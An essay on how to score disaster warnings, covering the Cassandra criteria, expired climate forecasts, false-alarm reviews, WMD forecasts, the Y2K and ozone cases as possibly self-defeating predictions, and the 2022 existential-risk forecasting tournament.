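Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy start with disasters in their book *Warnings* (2017). They call an expert whose accurate warning went unheeded a Cassandra, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Clarke describes some of their cases in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*. Before Hurricane Katrina, Ivor van Heerden modelled storm surges in Louisiana and concluded that the levees of New Orleans could not withstand such a storm. An American diplomat predicted the rise of Islamic State years in advance. Another of their Cassandras, Harry Markopolos, went to the US financial regulator six times with calculations showing that Bernard Madoff's investment fund was a fraud.

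Clarke and Eddy used such cases to build the "Cassandra coefficient", a template that covers the warner, the decision-makers, the issue and the critics. Clarke told Big Think that Cassandras are recognised experts who work from data, feel personally responsible for raising the alarm and have usually never predicted a disaster before. Officials are more likely to ignore them if nothing similar has happened before, if acting would be expensive or if nobody is clearly in charge. Clarke also asks whether critics challenge the data or just dismiss the warning. In a talk covered by MIT News in *Why we should welcome warnings*, he added that Cassandras ask other experts to prove them wrong.

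Some of Clarke and Eddy's criteria for judging warnings are useful. Someone who has never predicted a disaster before is at least not a permanent pessimist, and other experts can check a warning based on data. But Clarke and Eddy took their criteria from people who turned out to be right, so their cases can't show how many people who were wrong would also have met the criteria.

Suppose 1,000 experts each warn of a different disaster and 20 are right. Of those 20, 18 have all the traits of a Cassandra. The value of the traits then depends entirely on the other 980 experts (all these numbers are invented):

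| Share of wrong experts with the traits | Wrong experts with the traits | Chance that an expert with the traits is right |
|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 882 | 2% |
| **30%** | 294 | 6% |
| **1%** | about 10 | 65% |

A book about the 20 successes would read the same in all three cases.

Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, by a professional investor, discusses a Cassandra who predicted the near-collapse of Citigroup in 2008, and objects that thousands of equally competent people warn that something is wrong with a particular company. The reviewer ignores most of them because their correct warnings look too much like their mistaken ones. The reviewer also applied the book's criteria to the Madoff case, scoring the warner high, the decision-makers moderate, and the warning and the critics low, and so would have given the warning fairly low priority. If a sympathetic reader could score the case differently,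 the criteria need firmer definitions before anyone can test them.

The book also selects cases in which people ignored the warnings. It does mention one exception, a person who pointed to the tsunami of 869 and succeeded in getting a Japanese nuclear plant protected. The reviewer found little in the book to explain why this warning succeeded, except that the person who gave it may have been more confident or louder.

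One of the criteria could mislead. The climate scientist James Hansen predicts that seas will rise much faster than the United Nations' climate panel expects. According to Clarke, Hansen's critics accept his data but say he makes leaps of faith, and Clarke seems to count this in Hansen's favour. But a conclusion can be wrong even if the data behind it are right. Hansen also breaks the rule that a forecaster should never have predicted a disaster before, since he warned Congress about climate change in 1988. He was right then, which is a better reason to listen to him now than a lack of earlier predictions would be.

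Clarke and Eddy also applied their template to possible future disasters, including artificial intelligence, gene editing, nuclear proliferation, asteroid impacts, insecure internet-connected devices, drug-resistant disease and pandemics. This list is a fairer test because they published it before knowing the outcomes. COVID-19 broke out less than three years later. At the past rate of one pandemic every 27 years, the chance of one in any three years is roughly 10%, so Clarke and Eddy deserve some credit for the warning, though they would deserve more if they had included a deadline.

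Clarke told the MIT audience that seas could rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075. Six metres by 2075 would require an average of about 10 centimetres a year from 2017, roughly 20 times the current rate. Nobody can score this warning yet because the rise might accelerate, and even a much smaller rise wouldn't strictly prove Clarke wrong, since he said only that it "could" happen.

Clarke and Eddy want the White House to set up a National Warning Office to look for disasters that no agency is working on. The office could collect the missing evidence if it recorded every warning it received, including the ones it dismissed.

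### Forty-eight expired apocalypses

In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected forecasts of climate catastrophe, whether or not they were famous. According to their university's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), they found 79 predictions of a climate-caused apocalypse made since the first Earth Day in 1970. The dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020, and all of those predictions were wrong.

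As Rode and Fischbeck put it, apocalyptic forecasts "are observed only in their failure", because nobody would be left to record a success.

That doesn't hold for every forecast on their list. Charles, then Prince of Wales, repeatedly warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse", and the biologist Paul Ehrlich has predicted environmental collapse since 1970. People could survive either event and record it, so the failure of these forecasts counts against them.

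How much the failure of all 48 forecasts counts as evidence depends on how much the forecasts overlap. If each had an independent 10% chance of coming true, the probability that all would fail would be only 0.6%. But they all concern the same planet over the same few decades. If they were 48 versions of one forecast, the probability would be 90%. The actual probability is somewhere in between, and probably closer to 90%.

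The count is more informative about the dates. The 11 forecasts made before 2000 put the apocalypse 22 years away on average, and the 68 made later put it 21 years away, so Rode and Fischbeck conclude that it is always about 20 years off. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because if a disaster is equally likely every year, the expected wait never gets shorter. However, if the average wait is 21 years, the chance of getting through the 50 years from 1970 to 2020 without the disaster is only 9%. A constant yearly risk also gives no one a reason to be sure of a particular date.

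Many forecasts had deadlines shorter than the average. At most 11 of the 48 expired forecasts were made before 2000, so at least 37 of the 68 made in 2000 or later, more than half, expired within about 20 years.

The forecasters did worst on confidence. About 43% of the 79 forecasts mentioned no uncertainty. If we treat such a forecast as a 95% probability and the predicted event doesn't happen, its Brier score is 0.90, while a forecast of 10% would have scored 0.01. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, compared with less than half for non-scientists.

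Forecasts that mentioned uncertainty turned up in fewer online search results. Rode and Fischbeck suggest that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against science. Fame could explain part of this, since famous people get attention however they word their forecasts. Either way, someone who picks examples by searching the web will find too many overconfident forecasts by non-scientists.

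The list didn't include forecasts of temperature or rainfall, so none of this discredits them. Fischbeck says climate science has many solid results, and that the trouble often comes in predicting how a physical change will affect people, who can adapt. He and Rode advise scientists to make smaller, shorter-range forecasts regularly, so that the public can learn how accurate they are.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

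The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) presented selected cases in which authorities had ignored early warnings. Its editors also asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. In a later volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* looked for such examples among 88 cases that someone had described as over-regulation or a false scare.

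They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that it didn't exist. Their list of cases gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| **Real risk** | 28 |
| **Evidence still unsettled** | 32 |
| **Alarm that led to no regulation** | 11 |
| **Critics had looked at only part of the risk** | 7 |
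| **Trade-off between two risks** | 6 |
| **False positive** | 4 |

The four false positives were the 1976 swine flu programme, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiating food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false positives is misplaced.

Hansen and Tickner found four false alarms among 88 cases, or 5%, but this isn't the false alarm ratio for warnings in general, because most of the cases came from a few works by critics of health scares and regulation. The low number is surprising at first, since we would expect such a list to contain many false alarms. Hansen and Tickner's definition partly explains it. They exclude the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which was plainly a false alarm, because no government restricted the vaccine.

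If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, there would be 15 false alarms and 28 real risks, a false alarm rate of 35% across those 43 cases. That rate is probably too high, because the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. If a quarter of the unsettled cases turned out to be harmless and regulators had acted on those, false positives would triple from 4 to 12.

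Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects to the "real" verdicts in an earlier version of the review. He says that Hansen's team treated deliberately cautious assumptions as facts and statistical associations as proof of cause. Their evidence that the feared risks of dioxin were real included an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil. Cox argues that such criteria can make a nonexistent risk look real, which could explain why the team found so few false positives.

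This objection is serious because all the errors Cox describes would bias the count in the same direction. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might classify some cases differently. They also published all 88 verdicts, so critics can recode the full set, which would not be possible with a few selected stories.

### Expert forecasts of attacks with weapons of mass destruction

Forecasts with probabilities and dates are easier to score. Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 security experts in late 2004 and early 2005, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar 2005) reports their estimates of the chance of four kinds of attack anywhere in the world. The last column scores the median ten-year forecasts against what had happened by mid-2015.

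| Attack | Median, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Brier score, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear explosion** | 10% | 20% | 0.04 |
| **Biological, with numerous deaths** | 10% | 20% | 0.04 |
| **Chemical, with numerous deaths** | 15% | 15% | 0.02 |
| **Dirty bomb affecting a major part of a city** | 25% | 40% | 0.16 |

These scores are correct only if none of the attacks happened, which is debatable for chemical weapons. Insurgents in Iraq blew up trucks carrying chlorine in 2007, but the explosions, not the gas, seem to have caused most of the deaths. Sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus in 2013, but the question was about terrorists, and Western governments blamed the Syrian state. Counting either event as a terrorist chemical attack would raise the chemical score from 0.02 to 0.72 and the average of all four from 0.07 to 0.24.

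A decade without any of these attacks is only weak evidence that the experts were too pessimistic. If the four risks were independent, the experts' median estimates implied a 33% chance of such a decade and a 67% chance of at least one attack. That is close to Lugar's own statement that the combined risk could be as high as 70% over ten years, although he warned that nobody could calculate it by multiplying the separate figures, because the risks are related.

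The experts overestimated how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons. The median expert expected two new nuclear states within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. By 2025 there had been one, North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006. Of the 63 experts who answered the twenty-year question, only three expected fewer than two.

Lugar chose experts whose opinions he respected, not a random sample. He had himself helped to create the main American programme for securing Soviet weapons, and no respondent thought that their country spent too much on preventing proliferation. He listed the respondents' names but not who gave which answer, so we can score the group but not individuals, such as the four who put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 100%.

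In December 2008 the WMD Commission, set up by Congress and led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, forecast that unless the world acted decisively and urgently, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. The commission's *The Clock Is Ticking* repeats the forecast. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* says the original report never explained how the commission reached "more likely than not", beyond saying that it had talked to many experts.

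Whether the forecast came true depends on what counts as an attack. Henry Sokolski, a member of the commission, said in the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* that a single letter bomb that killed one or a few people would have counted under the government estimate behind the forecast. In 2013 two Americans separately posted letters containing ricin, a poison made from castor beans, to President Obama and others. Nobody died, and both senders were trying to frame someone else, so it is also doubtful whether they were terrorists. That same year prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction, because American criminal law applies the term to ordinary bombs. But the commission was concerned with biological and nuclear weapons, and by the end of 2013 terrorists had not carried out a deadly attack with either.

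If "more likely than not" means 55%, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.30 when the predicted event doesn't happen and 0.20 when it does. If the event doesn't happen, the evidence favours a rival forecast of 5% by about 2 to 1.

The forecast applied only if governments did not act decisively. The commissioners don't seem to have thought that governments had acted decisively, because the WMD Commission (2010) repeated the warning 13 months later. The Cato Institute and the Arms Control Association both quote the forecast without this condition.

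The Lugar experts had put the five-year risk of a nuclear or biological attack at about 19%, if we combine their median estimates for the two kinds of attack and treat the risks as independent. The commission put it above 50%. The two may disagree less than these figures suggest, because the Lugar survey asked about biological attacks with numerous deaths, and the commission's forecast may have included any attack.

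### A protocol for counting warnings

Suppose researchers want to know how far to trust think tanks that warn of biological attacks. They should first choose the sources and the period using criteria that don't depend on who was right. For example, they could take every think tank in a 2010 directory and collect all the reports each one published over the next ten years. If there are too many reports to read, they can take a random sample.

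*Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research* (2026) shows how to automate a similar project. Its software extracts suggestions for future research from language technology papers published between 1979 and 2025, then checks whether later papers followed them up. It keeps only papers that contain at least one suggestion. To count the disasters that reports missed and those they were right not to warn about, a study of warnings would also have to keep reports that contained no warnings and check them against a fixed list of possible disasters.

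The next step is to extract every warning in its original words, because paraphrasing easily introduces errors. For example, Johns Hopkins APL (2024) reproduces a passage from later literature that gives the Lugar experts' average of 29.2% as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States, although the experts were asked about an attack anywhere in the world. The researchers also need a rule for repeated warnings, because a think tank that issues the same five-year warning every January could otherwise score five hits from one attack.

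Extracting predictions by hand is slow. Arb Research, a consultancy, took about eight person-weeks to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tried to reproduce part of that work with OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model. The model found ten of the 14 predictions that Arb had found in one newspaper article by Asimov, and gave seven of those ten the same score as Arb.

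The model also found anywhere from 12 to 17 predictions in the same article, depending on the run, so the hit rate could vary too. Newer models should do better, and researchers could run several and compare the lists. Simpler software can narrow the search first. *Detecting Future-related Contexts of Entity Mentions* (2025) provides 19,540 Wikipedia sentences, roughly half of them about the future, for training software to find such sentences.

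Before looking at any outcomes, the researchers should decide what would count as each predicted event. For a biological attack, they might require at least ten deaths and a named agency's finding that the attack was deliberate. Many warnings will have no date, so the researchers can set a standard deadline, such as ten years, and report the results with and without those warnings. They should also report how many warnings were too vague to score, since a source that gives mostly vague warnings has told its readers little.

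Two people should then code each warning separately, without knowing the outcome when they interpret its wording. Simple agreement between them can be misleading when hits are rare. If each coder marks a random 5% of warnings as hits, they will still agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

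If the two coders agree on 95% of warnings, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905)/0.095, or about 0.47. This is only moderate agreement, and the disputed cases probably include many of the possible hits.

Software can also help determine outcomes. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions in autumn 2025 and resolve them in January 2026. A human expert checked 100 of the answers and found four errors. Careful checking took 13 minutes per question, so checking the whole set by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

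An error rate of 4% is fine for ordinary questions, about 30% of which resolved "yes", but it is more of a problem for disasters. One of the four errors was a "yes" that should have been "no". If software made that mistake for 1% of 1,000 warnings, only ten of which had come true, it would add about ten false hits and double the apparent total. A person should therefore check every hit.

The agents also tended not to declare questions void. The expert thought that three of the 100 questions had no valid answer, and the system caught only one of them. Those questions had passed strict checks for clarity. Old warnings are much vaguer, so software that always picks "yes" or "no" would probably make more mistakes on them.

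Finally, the researchers should publish the whole list of warnings, including the failures, with the original wording, the criteria and both coders' verdicts. Sources can also publish their own records. The annual State of AI Report makes about ten predictions each year and grades them publicly in the next edition. It lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025. The authors grade their own work, but readers can check every verdict. The 48% hit rate is hard to judge without knowing how difficult the predictions were.

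## Warnings that may have prevented the disaster

A count of hits and false alarms treats every warning not followed by a disaster as a failure, even if people acted on it. Suppose an engineer tells the owner of a dam that it will probably burst this winter unless the owner lowers the water level. The owner lowers it, and the dam holds. The warning is then counted as a false alarm, although the engineer may have been right. A warning that leads people to prevent the disaster it predicts is called a self-defeating prediction.

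An engineer whose warning was wrong could also claim that it prevented a disaster. The economist Quiggin (2004) makes this complaint about the year 2000 computer problem in *The Y2K scare*. He argues that officials who recommended expensive repairs risked little, because a lack of serious trouble "could always be attributed to the success of the remediation program".

The claim to score is therefore the conditional one, about what would have happened if nobody had acted. The difficulty is that somebody did.

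### Evidence about a disaster that didn't happen

Suppose an engineer says a dam has an 80% chance of bursting this winter if the water stays high, and a critic puts the chance at 1%. If lowering the water makes the dam safe whoever is right, both expect no burst, so a winter without one isn't evidence for either view. Someone who gave the engineer a 50% chance of being right in autumn should still do so in spring. If lowering the water only cuts the engineer's estimate to 20%, a winter without a burst favours the critic, but by just 1.2 to 1.

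Unprotected cases provide far more evidence. If five similar dams nearby kept their water high, the chance that all of them would hold was 0.03% on the engineer's figure and 95% on the critic's (treating the dams as independent). All five holding would therefore favour the critic's figure by about 3,000 to 1.

*What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) repeats a real case in which a warning may have prevented damage. On 31 December 1996, the software at an aluminium plant failed to handle the 366th day of a leap year, and the shutdown damaged equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard about the failure in time and overrode the computer by hand. Someone who knew only about the Tasmanian plant might have called the warning a false alarm.

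Partial damage is also evidence for a warning if it happens the way the warner described. Water seeping through the dam at the spot the engineer had named would support the warning, but a broken gate elsewhere would not, because unrelated faults are common whether or not the warning is correct.

If there are no unprotected cases to compare against, evaluators have to use a model to estimate what would have happened without action. The estimate deserves trust only if the same model has correctly predicted real outcomes in data it wasn't fitted to.

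Some claims of prevention can be rejected without applying any of these tests. For instance, the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme cannot be credited with stopping a pandemic, because the virus had already failed to spread in the months before vaccination began.

### The year 2000 problem

Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers were likely to read 2000 as 1900 and get ages, interest and expiry dates wrong. People worried more about embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pipelines and power stations. If many of these chips failed at once, the failures might spread from one industry to the next.

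Predictions about the Y2K bug ranged from costly disruption to catastrophe. The economist Ed Yardeni's *Y2K Book* (1998) said the odds of a recession were rising. The research firm Forrester predicted serious failures in the critical systems of 300 of the world's largest corporations, according to the history project Archives of IT. Paraguay's year 2000 coordinator expected so much disruption that the government would have to declare martial law, according to a January 2000 news report (*Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*).

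In July 1998 Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, told a university seminar that the millennium bug had a 5% chance of causing serious national disruption, a 15% chance of causing lesser but significant disruption, a 60% chance of causing indirect harm through business failures abroad, and a 20% chance of causing no measurable damage to the economy. He published these figures in *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson 1999), three weeks before 1 January 2000. The fourth outcome occurred, so his logarithmic score is 1.61, where lower is better. Someone who had given each outcome 25% would have scored 1.39.

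Anderson's forecast can't be defended by saying that repairs prevented the disaster, because he had already allowed for the repairs in his figures. The same is true of Taskforce 2000, a British business group that in November 1999 advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. The group knew about the repairs and thought them inadequate, so its warning was an ordinary false alarm.

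Y2K repairs cost about $100 billion in the United States, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Worldwide estimates range from $300 billion to $500 billion, though Thomas, who led a consultancy's Y2K work, admits they rest on little evidence.

Many things still went wrong. The Senate committee's list includes a one-day delay to $50 million in Medicare payments, 800 slot machines that shut down in Delaware, and a boiler pump failure that left 8,900 people in the Russian far east without heat, though the committee could not confirm that the date caused every incident. An American spy satellite system also failed for a few hours, which Thomas blames on a faulty repair. The most harmful case he describes was in Britain, where a laboratory computer miscalculated women's ages and more than 150 pregnant women got wrong results from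 tests for Down's syndrome. But Umpleby (2017), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, reports that 80% of failures were insignificant, 16% caused brief interruptions and 4% caused significant ones.

### Those who prepared and those who didn't

Quiggin mainly argues that countries and small firms that did little fared as well as those that did a lot. Italy's official year 2000 body didn't meet until February 1999. Much of eastern Europe had more pressing problems. Many of America's 23 million small businesses waited to see what broke, and few reported serious trouble.

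Defenders of the repairs reply that the unprepared were better protected than they seemed. When Italy's coordinator began asking the main utilities about their systems, they told him the work was done. According to Umpleby, multinational companies had been helping their Italian suppliers, and nobody had told the government. Late starters also paid less. Repairing a line of business software cost $1 to $2 in 1996 but only a few cents by the end, because automatic tools had improved. By one index, roughly dollars spent per telephone, Italy still spent $97, about half the United States' $195.

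The same index, from the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations, ranges from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The Senate committee lists eight kinds of fault in Sweden and one in Bulgaria. Sweden had more computers that could fail and perhaps more people reporting failures, so the comparison doesn't show that repairs cause faults. Official reporting was poor everywhere. On the Center's website, 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents, while journalists were describing several.

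Quiggin has a good answer to the point about borrowed knowledge. If Italy could safely wait and copy other people's repairs, Australia could have done the same and saved much of the A$12 billion it is said to have spent. But not everyone could have waited, because someone had to make the repairs first.

Anderson's survey of Cambridge University has the same limitation. The university has more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, whose work ranges from treating patients to running particle accelerators and catering. He found no fault that would have done serious harm if the university had ignored it until January. But he left out scanners and other major equipment that would have failed without patches, because the manufacturers had already supplied the patches. His survey therefore shows that the university's own effort achieved little, but not what would have happened if the manufacturers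 had also done nothing.

The comparison between countries similarly gives good reason to think that many organisations could have spent much less, given what everyone else was doing, but it includes no case in which nobody repaired anything.

In late 1998, experts expected the Y2K bug to make 2–3% of embedded chips fail. In tests during the last months of 1999, the failure rate was 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. If those tests measured how the chips themselves handled the date, repairs can't explain the gap, and the most frightening part of the warning was largely mistaken.

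The other evidence is what happened in 1999. The consultancy Gartner expected 35% of failures to come that year, as computers began to handle dates in 2000. If Forrester was right that 300 corporations would have serious failures, about 105 of them should have had one by December. Quiggin knew of no critical failures and took zero as the best estimate for 2000. That was slightly overconfident, because by the rule of three a count of zero is compatible with an expected number of up to three, and so with nearly six in 2000, which is still far below 300. There were smaller failures, such as the British card machines that checked dates four working days ahead and started rejecting valid cards in the last days of December.

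People drew opposite conclusions from the calm at Y2K. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, said in an interview, *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), that it showed the repairs had succeeded. Ben Best, who had spent months raising the alarm, wrote in *The Y2K Computer Bug* (2000) that he had been "spectacularly wrong", though he too could have credited the repairs. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* found nine years later that no official or academic body had looked into whether the money was well spent.

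### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere. There ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms, which attack ozone:

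*Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂*
*ClO + O → Cl + O₂*

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Nobody had predicted this ozone hole. The theory implied slow thinning, mostly around 40 kilometres up, but the hole opened within weeks each spring at less than half that height. The chlorine turned out to be reacting on icy clouds that form in the polar winter. In 1987 research aircraft flew into the hole and found that ozone was low where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the equations, was high. Molina and Rowland had correctly identified chlorine as the cause, but the damage came sooner than anyone expected and in a different place.

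Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The first version only required them to halve CFC production, and later amendments ended nearly all of it. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports that chlorine and similar substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole. The WMO expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

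*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world without a treaty to limit CFCs and similar gases. In the simulation, emissions of these gases grew by 3% a year, about half the rate of the early 1970s. The simulated planet had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. In the 2050s, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapsed, which surprised the modellers.

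The 17% is easier to believe than the 67%, which assumes that emissions grow 3% a year from 1987 to 2065, a tenfold increase. It is hard to imagine governments doing nothing for 78 years while sunburn and skin cancer spread, and the United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The simulated damage from unlimited CFCs is therefore more than the treaty alone prevented.

Such models deserve some trust because scientists can check them against measurements of the atmosphere. *State of the Climate in 2025* (2026) plots measured ozone alongside a set of simulations. In the upper stratosphere, ozone fell until the late 1990s and has since begun to recover, as expected from the chemistry. The match is poorer at lower altitudes, where ozone outside the polar regions has not recovered as simulated.

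### Applying the three tests

| | Year 2000 problem | Ozone depletion |
|---|---|---|
| **Unprotected cases** | Late starters and small firms had little serious trouble, but they benefited from other people's repairs | None, because there is only one atmosphere |
| **Partial damage along the predicted path** | Many faults in bills, payments and records, but no spreading failures of power or telephones | Heavy ozone loss caused by chlorine from CFCs, though not where anyone expected it |
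| **Model checked on other data** | None for the economy, and chip tests contradicted the early failure estimates | Models match the upper stratosphere well and the lower stratosphere less well |

The ozone warning passes two of the three tests, and the third doesn't apply. The case that it prevented a disaster is about as strong as it could be without a second Earth for comparison.

The year 2000 warning should be scored as two separate warnings, because a single verdict would be wrong about one of them. Programmers correctly warned that accounting and payment systems would go wrong if they weren't repaired, and their repairs prevented a great deal of trouble, though nobody knows how much. The predictions that chips would bring down power grids were mostly a false alarm.

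### What to write down beforehand

Warners who expect people to listen should give two probabilities, one for each course of events, and say what counts as action. For example:

*If a small firm does nothing, there is a 10% chance that computer faults will close it for at least a week in January 2000. If it installs its suppliers' updates by October 1999, the chance is 1%.*

Some firms will ignore any warning, so a judge can later score both what the warning predicted with precautions and what it predicted without them. Warners should name these unprotected cases in advance. Otherwise, critics will pick the cases that did well, and supporters will pick the ones that did badly. Warners should also say how much help those cases will get from others. If someone had noted in 1998 that multinationals were fixing the Y2K bug at Italy's utilities, few people would have treated Italy as unprepared.

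These warnings also need to include dated predictions of early damage. Gartner's 35% figure for 1999 was useful for this reason, and it would have been more useful with a predicted number of failures. Any model behind a warning should come with forecasts of things people can measure soon, such as the share of chips that fail when an engineer sets the clock forward.

If everyone acts on a warning, its conditional forecast of what would happen without action can't be checked, so a warner who wants action can exaggerate without penalty. Leaving a few randomly chosen cases unprotected makes the forecast testable. For example, an inspector could repair 95 of 100 cash registers and leave the other five, chosen at random, until January. No one can do this with the ozone layer or a nuclear reactor, and an AI company that credits its safety measures for a lack of harm would rarely want to. In those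 cases, evaluators have to rely on the early damage and the model's other forecasts, which are both much stronger evidence if they were recorded before anyone acted.

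## Forecasting tournaments on catastrophic risk

A forecasting tournament produces a complete record of forecasts, which is hard to reconstruct from old columns and speeches. The organisers fix the questions and the rules for resolving them, and participants answer with probabilities. The organisers keep every answer, so nobody can leave out a failed forecast later. Everyone answers the same questions, so a judge can compare individuals, which Lugar's survey of security experts didn't allow.

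From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, sponsored a large forecasting tournament on world events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites it as evidence that tracking accuracy can identify people who do much better than simple baselines. The best forecasters became known as superforecasters, but they were judged on questions about the near future, usually no more than two years ahead.

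Longer forecasts can take decades to score. *Long range subjective probability* uses questions that Tetlock asked experts in 1988 and 1997 about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons. Some of the answers were not known until 2022. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The researchers had picked these subjects because change in them is rare and its precursors are known, so forecasts about a new technology are probably harder.

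### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that includes Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or other risks.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a tournament with four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated the questions again and revised their forecasts. Participants could win money for accuracy on the nearer-term questions and for written explanations that persuaded others. On questions about years after 2030, the prizes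 went to those who best predicted other participants' answers.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cite figures from the full report showing that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes these risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suggests that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, which could have raised their estimates.

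### Estimates for 2100

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The table gives each group's median probability by 2100. The AI figures come from a summary by Hadshar and the institute.

| | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| **AI catastrophe** | 2.13% | 12% |
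| **AI extinction** | 0.38% | 3% |
| **Nuclear catastrophe** | 4% | 8% |
| **Nuclear extinction** | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| **Catastrophe from any cause** | 9% | 20% |
| **Extinction from any cause** | 1% | 6% |

The institute asked about disease in a separate survey after the tournament because its funders worried that discussing it might spread dangerous information. The superforecasters' median estimates add up to a 1.8% chance of a catastrophe, slightly more than half of it from natural diseases, and a 0.012% chance of extinction, nearly all of it from engineered diseases.

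The two groups' estimates of the risk from nuclear weapons differ by a factor of two for catastrophe and by a factor of more than seven for extinction. They seem to disagree more about whether a nuclear winter could kill nearly everyone than about whether there will be a war. Their estimates of the risk from AI differ widely for both catastrophe and extinction.

These numbers are rough. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was 1%, but their medians for extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and natural events such as asteroids add up to only about 0.47%. The medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median for all causes, and other causes are possible, but it is hard to think of one likely enough to account for the difference.

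Participants also had trouble choosing a base rate. Many took the rate of nuclear catastrophe to be zero, since Hiroshima and Nagasaki were far below the threshold. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which gave one or two events in 77 years. One team noted that the choice of base rate could change an estimate tenfold or more. Some used the rule of three to set an upper limit on the risk, but that limit rules out almost nothing here, because it is high enough to make a catastrophe by 2100 about 95% likely.

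Some participants tried to count Cold War near misses and estimate the probability that each would have ended in war. They had to decide what counted as a near miss, and some incidents may still be secret.

The outcome won't settle the argument either. If there is no AI catastrophe by 2100, the evidence will favour the superforecasters' forecast of 2.13% over the experts' 12% by only 1.1 to 1, whereas a catastrophe would favour the experts' forecast by almost 6 to 1.

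Discussion did not bring the groups into agreement either. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill into good shared predictions. Few people changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies to a forecast and forgetting the details in the meantime.

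Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people look for evidence that confirms their views when an outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

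By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They concerned AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's.

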